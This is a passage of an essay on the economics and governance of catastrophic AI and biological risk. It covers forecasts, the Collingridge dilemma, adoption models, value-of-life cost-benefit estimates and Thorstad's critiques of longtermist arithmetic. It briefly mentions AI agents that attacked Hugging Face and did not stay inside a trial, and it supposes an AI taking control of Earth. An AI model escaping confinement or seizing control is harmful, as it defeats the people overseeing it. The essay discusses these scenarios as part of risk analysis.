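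Recent evidence gives the faster forecasts some support. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Toby Ord, however, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 EA Forum discussion of his work. He also gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so a forecast of slower progress doesn't imply that the danger is small.

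None of these dates is a forecast of when AI could kill everyone. AI might help a terrorist design a pathogen well before it could do every office job. But AI might not meet RAND's requirement that it keep running without human maintainers until long after AGI, because the institute's definition of AGI requires no physical skills. Anyone who uses an AGI forecast as a deadline has to explain which ability creates the danger and why that ability should arrive at the same time as AGI.

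### The Collingridge dilemma

Uncertainty about when a danger will arrive matters more because governments often cannot wait for harm to appear and then respond effectively. David Collingridge explained why in *The social control of technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to control, but people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

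By the time a technology's effects are visible, companies and users have an interest in keeping it, and they resist new rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars. People put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open, choose technologies that tolerate mistakes, and make decisions they can correct later, rather than rely on better prediction. He also thought a system of many small units allowed more freedom than one with a few very large units.

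This advice applies only partly to extinction risks. It supports refusing to build something that nobody could recall, such as a mirror bacterium. But people can correct a decision after the harm appears only if they survive it. His preference for small units also suits power stations better than laboratories that can build pathogens, because a dangerous technology is harder to supervise when it is spread across many small units.

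The dilemma also varies in severity. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have managed new technologies fairly well when they already understood how the harm would occur, when they could build precautions into equipment and routines, or when the risk came from research rather than widespread use. They have done worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, harms that depend heavily on how people react, and broad capabilities that are hard to define. Nuclear power's risks were complex and hard to calculate, but they were easier to control because a few competent operators ran the plants.

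On these criteria, engineered pathogens are an easier case than AI, because scientists understand how infections spread. Geoengineering depends heavily on how other countries respond. AI has all three difficult features, but developers train the most capable models in a limited number of large data centres, so governments have some of the advantage they had with nuclear power. They will lose much of it if cheaper methods let many more people train such models.

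Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the harm, so the later stage of the dilemma would never arrive. Governments have to rely on smaller accidents, tests and theory instead. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends asking, for any policy proposal, what evidence would change the decision and whether that evidence is likely to arrive before the harm becomes irreversible.

### A model of waiting

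*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster at an unknown time. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back.

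Let μ be the probability that there will be a disaster, given that none has happened yet, and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike. As quiet years pass, μ falls:

μ(t) / (1 − μ(t)) = [μ(0) / (1 − μ(0))] × e^(−λt).

With Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative values, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 quiet years μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. If η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back, the sector should adopt the new technology when

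yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × (total discounted loss if the sector is stuck after a disaster).

They set η at 50% and damages at one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. Their formula implies that adoption starts very slowly, with about 3% of sectors using the technology after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40.

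A technology that grows faster should be adopted more slowly. At a growth rate of 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. One reason is that a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful. Another is that faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt the technology faster.

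In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government can slow them with taxes, or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

These results depend on how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, so delaying adoption doesn't slow learning. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers the opposite case, in which regulators learn from real use. Faster adoption then generally reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if society can reverse course. This argument works for a faulty tutoring program, which a school can stop using, but not for a disaster that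 kills everyone the first time it happens.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can expand a technology but never shrink it, and some side effects take time to appear. A cap on the technology's scale, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives, gives the best guaranteed result across a wide range of possibilities about what the company privately knows and wants. The guarantee does not cover a regulator who is wrong about the danger from the start, because the model gives the regulator and the company the same initial probability. It also requires that the regulator can see how far the company has expanded the technology and can stop it from going further.

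Another approach is to learn from use in a confined setting. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They prefer this to taxes because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs. A trial is reversible only if the system stays inside it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not stay inside theirs.

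Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits extinction imperfectly even if waiting does teach people about the danger. Their society survives the disaster and half of its affected sectors return to the old technology, so the model understates how bad the worst outcome could be. But it may also overstate how much people learn by waiting, because it treats the danger as a fixed fact that becomes less likely with each year that passes without a disaster. Ten safe years with weak AI systems would provide little evidence about the safety of a much stronger one. Slower adoption by banks and hospitals also would not stop a single laboratory from building the system that people fear, so a government worried about extinction would have to slow development as well as use.

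### The cost of a wrong date

Rules that come too early can do damage. In the 1970s diplomats expected companies to soon begin mining metals from the deep seabed, and they wrote detailed mining rules into the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982. The United States and other industrial countries objected to those rules. The whole treaty, which also covers shipping and fishing, came into force only in 1994, after negotiators agreed to change the mining rules. No company had started commercial mining by then, and none did in the next thirty years.

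An early rule can also target the wrong form of a technology. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set duties mainly according to a system's intended use. That approach suits a program for screening job applicants better than a chatbot with no single purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models.

A predicted date that proves too early hurts the argument as well as the policy. If an author says disaster will come by 2030 and it does not, readers will reasonably trust the next warning less. A forecast of a 20% chance by 2030 would be easier to defend if no disaster came, but it is much less useful for getting a law passed.

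*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, tries to avoid depending on a date by leaving open whether and when transformative AI will arrive. It argues that anyone who thinks such AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. The argument is persuasive for measures that would be useful anyway. The Federation of American Scientists thinks better testing, more openness about what AI systems can do, and more expertise in government could win support from people with very different expectations of AI. The argument is less persuasive for expensive measures, because a government would start paying for them now and might not benefit until 2080.

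Late regulation is usually a smaller problem than it would be for technologies that could cause human extinction. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts pollution control as a broad success even though the rules lagged behind the cars and factories, but only if nature can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Dirty air harmed people for decades while governments caught up, but they could still clean it afterwards.

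## Valuing prevention for people alive today

The fourth premise of the argument is that the loss would be immense. A catastrophe that killed billions of people would be an immense loss for those people alone, so the premise can be defended without assuming that it matters whether future generations ever exist, which many people doubt. Several authors have estimated how much reducing the risk would be worth to people alive today. Most use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with its benefits in money.

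### The value of lost output

The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief makes its estimate in a few lines. World output was then $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a 3% discount rate, which makes a dollar next year count about 3% less than a dollar today, all future output was worth $70 trillion ÷ 0.03, or more than $2,000 trillion. The brief spreads a 10% risk of technological catastrophe evenly over a century, which gives 0.1% a year, and assumes that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the total value. The expected loss is then

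0.001 × 0.1 × $2,000 trillion = $200 billion a year.

The total includes output produced after everyone now alive has died, but at 3% about three-quarters of the total comes from the first 50 years. The $200 billion is the value of removing the risk entirely, so a policy that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $20 billion a year. The estimate leaves out the value of the lives themselves, which is much larger.

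### A $400 billion programme

Governments usually value lives using the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected life saved. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies base their figures mainly on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. At $7 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $2,300 trillion, as much as the brief's figure for all the world's future output.

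In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this method to assess a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and use Toby Ord's probabilities for the risks over a century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war.

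| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over a century | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | 17% |
| Risk over a decade | 1 − 0.83^(1/10) | 1.85% |
| Cut in that risk from the programme | Assumed | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
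| Value after discounting at 7% for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Cost of the programme | Projected | $400 billion |

The 5/9 is there because at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would die. Shulman and Thornley chose several inputs to make the test hard to pass. The $7 million is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7% is the higher of the two discount rates that federal guidance prescribed. They also count all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the programme passes even if only their benefit is counted. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point cut that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

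The measures Shulman and Thornley list would cost only about $320 billion in total, with about $300 billion of that going to pandemics, including a network to monitor water for new pathogens. They allot up to $10 billion each to AI and nuclear war, although AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk. Ord's 3% estimate for engineered pandemics is about 0.3% a decade, so the pandemic measures would need to remove a third of that risk if they had to produce the whole 0.1-percentage-point cut. The share would be smaller if, as Shulman and Thornley believe, a pandemic that kills 5 billion people is more likely than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe.

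The pandemic measures can also be defended without forecasting anything unprecedented. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent a fifth of them to achieve this. This is the best-supported part of the case, but it is only a reason to prepare for ordinary pandemics.

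### How far the result depends on its inputs

The calculated benefit depends on the 0.1-point cut, not the 17%, which only makes a cut of that size look plausible. The cut is Shulman and Thornley's judgement rather than a measurement. They illustrate it by imagining a vast set of worlds that reflects everything people know and don't know about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. This only restates the 0.1-point cut, and showing whether such programmes work requires separate evidence.

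Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so the $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points (0.1 × 400/646). That is roughly 3% of the assumed 1.85% risk, which seems a modest requirement. If the true risk were 0.1% a decade, however, the programme would have to remove more than 60% of it. At 0.05% a decade, even removing the whole risk would not justify the cost.

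The 2022 forecasting tournament gives some idea of how large the risk might be. Its superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity at 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%. Spread evenly over the forecast period, these come to about 1.2% and 0.13% a decade. A disaster that kills 5 billion people falls between the two in severity, so on these figures the programme would need to remove between 5% and 48% of the risk.

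Two of the assumptions make 17% too high. Ord's 10% for AI is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which billions of people might survive. The 5% for nuclear war includes every full-scale war, on the assumption that each would kill at least 5 billion people, but some researchers doubt that the climate effects would be so severe.

The programme also looks less attractive by the standards of medicine. Shulman and Thornley value the 0.1-point cut at $412 billion, barely more than the programme's cost, when each additional year of healthy life is valued at $100,000. At $50,000, a threshold American analysts often use, the cut would be worth $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. They reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the mid-1990s and has no principled basis, and that many of the individual measures would pass anyway.

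### How much to spend on AI risk

Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts by noting that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person.

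In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of the period. If they spend a share s of income each year for ten years, the remaining risk is

δ(s) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(10s)].

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the share of that fraction that spending a year's national income would remove. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at 50%. With no weight on future generations, optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of national income every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with other values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of income, and in a third of the runs it was zero because the risk was too small or spending did too little. In an interview with Gilson (2026),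 Jones said the right amount was at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year.

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the paper's inputs. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost each person 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 at the $56,000 a year that Jones uses. The risk would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods, which understates the cost of the spending by a factor of ten. In a direct comparison of costs and benefits using his other baseline values, even the first dollar would be worth spending only if the risk over the decade were above about 2%.

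Jones also gives a simpler estimate, in which spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01%. On this estimate, the right amount to spend is 1.8% of income, or about 0.2% after the same correction. Even 0.2% would be more than $50 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley put current spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million. Jones may therefore be right that society spends too little, even if his figures are much too high.

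The case for spending on prevention depends more on how much the spending would reduce the risk than on the value assigned to a life. With Jones's baseline values, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower the combined risk from the three dangers they consider by at least 0.1 percentage points, over 20 times as much. Neither estimate is based on the results of past spending.

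### When the living might accept the risk

Counting only people alive today does not always favour caution, because they would also receive the benefits of a dangerous technology. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should continue until

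value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ extinction risk.

The right-hand side is 10. In the United States the left-hand side is about 6, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society should not run the AI.

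In his second model, the risk occurs only once, when AI is adopted, and growth without AI is 2% a year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much it can improve anyone's life. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because a person can weigh years gained directly against years lost. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones includes people born later in his measure of welfare, but the figures would be the same for people alive today who discounted their own future by 1% a year.

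The last column applies only if the choice is between adopting the AI now and never adopting it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. With his numbers, a ten-year delay would expose each person to about a 5% chance of dying in the meantime from causes that AI could have prevented. Ignoring lost consumption, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the extinction risk by more than about five percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 2% would have no reason to wait that long, but they would have a strong reason if they put it at 20% and thought research could halve it.

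### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations multiply a probability by a loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes the result may be infinite, and his main example was climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he put the chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries at 5%, and of more than 20°C at 1%, but stressed that these were extremely crude guesses.

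Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. In Weitzman's model an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), where γ has the same meaning as in Jones's. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90% of its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%. The amount that people should give up today for one certain unit of future consumption is

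β × E[C^(−γ)],

where β is a discount for time and E means the average over all possible futures.

This average is finite if the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution whose spread is known. But people have to estimate the spread, and no finite number of observations can rule out that it is much wider than it looks. Allowing for this gives the distribution fat tails, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. The value of an extra unit then rises faster than the probability falls, which makes the average infinite. Taken literally, this dismal theorem implies that society should sacrifice almost everything it has now for a slightly more secure future.

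Weitzman does not recommend that. He makes the answer finite by limiting the loss to a number similar to the value of a statistical life, but for the end of civilisation or the natural world. The right policy then depends heavily on that number, which nobody knows. The economist William Nordhaus (2010) points out that the theorem holds only when the distribution has fat tails and people are strongly averse to risk. The model also treats the loss as unlimited as consumption approaches zero, whereas people accept small risks of death every day for modest rewards.

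The loss to people alive today is limited, because nobody can lose more than their life. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion. A one in a million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion, and a one in a billion chance is an expected loss of $80 million, so very small probabilities do not automatically outweigh everything else. The theorem is still a reason not to leave out the worst outcomes merely because their probabilities are uncertain. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particulars.

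### Putting a price on everyone's death

The $80,000 trillion estimate applies a figure based on slightly dangerous jobs to the death of everyone. One difficulty is the size of the risk. Studies often ask what people would pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800, which is not far outside the range of those studies, and would cost about $1,200 a person over the decade. Jones's 1% risk is 100 times the usual one, and few people could pay $100,000 to avoid it. The more income people have already given up, the less they will pay for each further reduction, so the standard figure overstates what they would pay to avoid large risks.

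Jones treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. On his account, a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people see the two differently, and that this could justify more caution about extinction.

Adding up individual deaths also makes extinction only about 1% worse, for people alive today, than a catastrophe that kills 99% of them. This makes the case for prevention easier to make, because nobody has to show how the last survivors would die. But on this view extinction has no special importance, and anyone who thinks it does needs a further argument about what would be lost besides the lives of people now alive.

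Actual spending suggests that governments value lives saved from such disasters at much less than the standard figure. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, generously puts American spending on asteroid defence at $3 billion and guesses that it halved the danger. By her calculation, this lowered the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points, equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives. The implied value is about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

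That calculation counts an asteroid large enough to destroy a city as though it would kill every American. Without those smaller asteroids, the implied value rises to about $1.2 million, which is still far below the standard figure. But low spending does not prove that people care little about extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge.

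She also points out that a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone else, so other governments can leave it to pay. The same is true of research that makes AI safer. Limits on AI development are even harder to secure, because a country that ignores them could gain economically while increasing the danger for everyone. An American cost-benefit analysis that counts only American lives leaves out about 96% of the people a programme would protect. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a group of countries that shared the cost.

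## Valuing prevention for future generations

Derek Parfit thought that most of what extinction would destroy lies beyond the lives of people now alive. He compared a war that kills 99% of people, whose survivors might rebuild within a few centuries, with one that kills everyone, which would also prevent every later life and end science, art and any progress towards a more just world. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and might last for millions of years, so nearly all of its history may still be to come.

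Sagan's 500 trillion future people are the result of a short multiplication. He took a steady population of about five billion, replaced every 100 years for ten million years, which he considered typical for a successful species. Bostrom's calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives a larger number. If one billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. He regards this as conservative, because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

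10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cut the risk 100,000 times as much, yet when they counted only Americans it saved an expected 181,500 lives.

### What one safer century is worth

Bostrom's multiplication assumes that if humanity avoids one catastrophe, it will survive the whole billion years. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how much safety this requires. If r is the period risk, here the chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving ten million centuries is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r must be about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6), roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% that some authors estimate for this century. Cutting cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the whole billion years, by just 10⁻⁸ may therefore require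 an enormous fall in the risk per century.

People alive now have little control over risks a million centuries away. Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, therefore asks what it is worth to lower the risk in this century alone, using a simple model that Toby Ord devised. If every century of human life has the same value v, and r never changes, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

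At a risk of 20% a century the future is worth 4v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for what follows, which adds up to v/r. The policy is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = fv,

whatever r is. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but survival then brings only five centuries on average. Halving a 2% risk raises it by one point, and survival brings 50 centuries. Both are worth half a century of human life, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

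If the policy lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% a century, but 0.005v when it is 20%. With Bostrom's population of one billion and a constant risk of 20% a century, his cut of 10⁻⁸ is worth about 50 lives instead of 100 million.

A high extinction risk makes it more likely that prevention is needed. But if the risk stays high, the descendants of anyone saved from one catastrophe will probably die in another before long. This complicates the argument that extinction risk deserves priority because it is high.

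More optimistic assumptions do not remove the problem. If the risk is 20% a century, a policy that cut it by a tenth in every future century would still be worth only five-ninths of v. The value of a century might also grow, because there are more people or they live better. This growth would make reducing risk more valuable, especially when the risk is already low. If the value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth 100 times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% a century, and almost 50,000v when it is 0.2%.

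### The time of perils

The most promising way out is to deny that the risk stays constant. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which takes its name from a phrase of Sagan's, extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and q in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

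fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The term before the plus sign is never more than v. The term after it is the value of a safe future multiplied by the chance that the policy prevents extinction and humanity then survives the remaining dangerous centuries. The table shows the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
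|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

For prevention to be of great value to future generations, the period of danger has to be short and the later risk very low. *High risk, low reward* uses the analogy of a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. If the same daily risk lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they spend today, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

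When the dangerous period is short, a high risk no longer reduces the value of prevention. Under the formula, the benefit from reaching the safe period is greatest when r, the risk per century, is 1/N, which is 50% for a danger lasting two centuries and 10% for one lasting ten.

The hypothesis needs a reason to expect the risk to fall. The usual explanation for the high risk today is that new technologies have made this century dangerous, but more powerful ones could make the next century worse. Sagan argued that humanity has become powerful without becoming wise, and that its wisdom might still catch up with its power. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity.

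Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why this should happen soon or how far it would lower the risk. A government that cared about all of humanity would have more reason to prevent extinction than one that cared only about its own citizens. But China and India each have about a sixth of the world's people, so for them the stakes would rise only about sixfold, and for the United States about 25-fold. The risk would have to fall 200-fold to get from 20% to 0.1%. A government with six times as much at stake would not necessarily cut the risk even to a sixth.

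Leopold Aschenbrenner has made a more precise argument from economics. In his 2020 model, as people grow richer they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well moves workers and research into safety. Under some conditions the risk rises at first and then falls exponentially towards zero, which gives humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but points out that the danger in the model comes from consumption. Engineered pathogens and AI become more dangerous through technical progress, which would continue even if people stopped buying more. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Societies also don't allocate their resources as well as the model assumes, because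 each country would rather let others pay for safety.

Another hope is that humanity will spread to other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 a century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks combined. An infected traveller could take a pathogen to Mars, and a small colony there would be unlikely to stop an AI that had already taken control of the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be much safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia, which is too late to make the dangerous period short.

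*High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI ends the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that can control every other risk. This is a large omission, because many of the people most worried about AI also think it could become powerful enough to do this. However, such an authority might itself be an existential catastrophe.

Risk would also have to stay low, because a single century with a one in ten risk reduces humanity's chances of survival about as much as 100,000 centuries at one in a million. Thorstad describes this as a problem of coordination between generations, since each would have to make sacrifices for people it will never meet and could not punish later generations that refused. The arguments for the time of perils leave it possible but unproven. Whether that is enough to justify prioritising prevention depends on how large the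 safe future would be and how much weight to give a small chance of reaching it.

### Three corrections to a biosecurity estimate

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the value of future lives to assess a proposal to bring all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost over a century at about $250 billion. They assumed that it would lower the extinction risk from disease by only 1% of its original level, because anyone who designed a pathogen capable of causing extinction would try to make it defeat medical defences.

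The cost per life-year is C/(N × L × R), where C is the $250 billion, N is the expected number of extinctions from disease in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the 1% cut. They set L at 10¹⁶, or ten billion people for about a million years. With the highest probability from their survey model, the cost is

$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125 per life-year.

Thorstad thinks this calculation makes all three of the mistakes in his title. One is to ignore background risk, the extinction risk from all other sources. Preventing an engineered pandemic does not save a million years of human life if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. If b is the biological risk and r is the total risk per century, a 1% cut in b in every century adds about 10¹² × 0.01b/r² life-years, while the same cut in this century alone adds 10¹² × 0.01b/r.

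| Source of the probability | Original estimate | Total risk 20%, cut in every century | Total risk 20%, cut in this century only | Total risk 1%, cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
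| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The survey row differs from the one in Thorstad's working paper of July 2023, which he listed as forthcoming in *Ethics*. He gives $50 to $200 for a cut in every century and $250 to $1,000 for a cut in this one, because he copied the lowest survey probability as 0.005 when the original is 0.0005. In the last column he has $13 where the table has $25, apparently because he used a biological risk of 2% in a world where the total risk is 1%.

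Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of one century of protection, and their N counts catastrophes in one century. Thorstad treats the $250 billion as lowering the risk in every future century, and so also faults the original estimate for looking at cumulative risk instead of period risk. Their mistake was to assume that nothing else would end humanity for a million years. The fair comparison is therefore with the columns for a cut in this century, which are worse for biosecurity than the figure of $50 to $200.

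For comparison, Thorstad uses about $100 per life-year, based on the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life through the best global health programmes. At a total risk of 20%, reducing this century's risk costs more than that per life-year in every row. The survey row is still good value by the standards of rich countries, where health services often pay up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life.

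The remaining correction is to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that the population stays at ten billion. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and most demographers expect the world's population to peak before 2100 and then decline. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 children per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion people are ever born after today. Twenty-five billion lives of 80 years make 2 × 10¹² life-years, one five-thousandth of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure. Even with no background risk, this would raise the survey model's cost to between $625 and $25,000 per life-year. Adding background risk would make less difference than it does with a steady population, because most of these births would happen in the next few centuries.

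A shrinking population also weakens Parfit's comparison, which assumes that the survivors of the smaller war recover. If the population never returns to its previous level, that war also prevents most future lives. According to Thorstad, work by the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggests that wars and famines well short of extinction could prevent between 1% and 10% as many future lives as extinction would.

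These projections could easily be wrong over such long periods. Groups with large families might become a larger share of the population, or new technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling even in the groups where they are highest, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. This is reasonable evidence about the next century, but much weaker evidence about the next thousand.

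Population dynamics matter even if humanity settles space. Christian Tarsney modelled a future in which, after a thousand years, people start to spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, spending a million dollars on helping humanity survive the next millennium does more good than spending it on global health if the annual extinction risk is below about 0.0135%, or 1.3% a century. Thorstad changed only the speed of settlement. If settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving five light years to the next, the risk has to be below about 0.15% a century for the same result to hold.

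### A small chance of lasting safety

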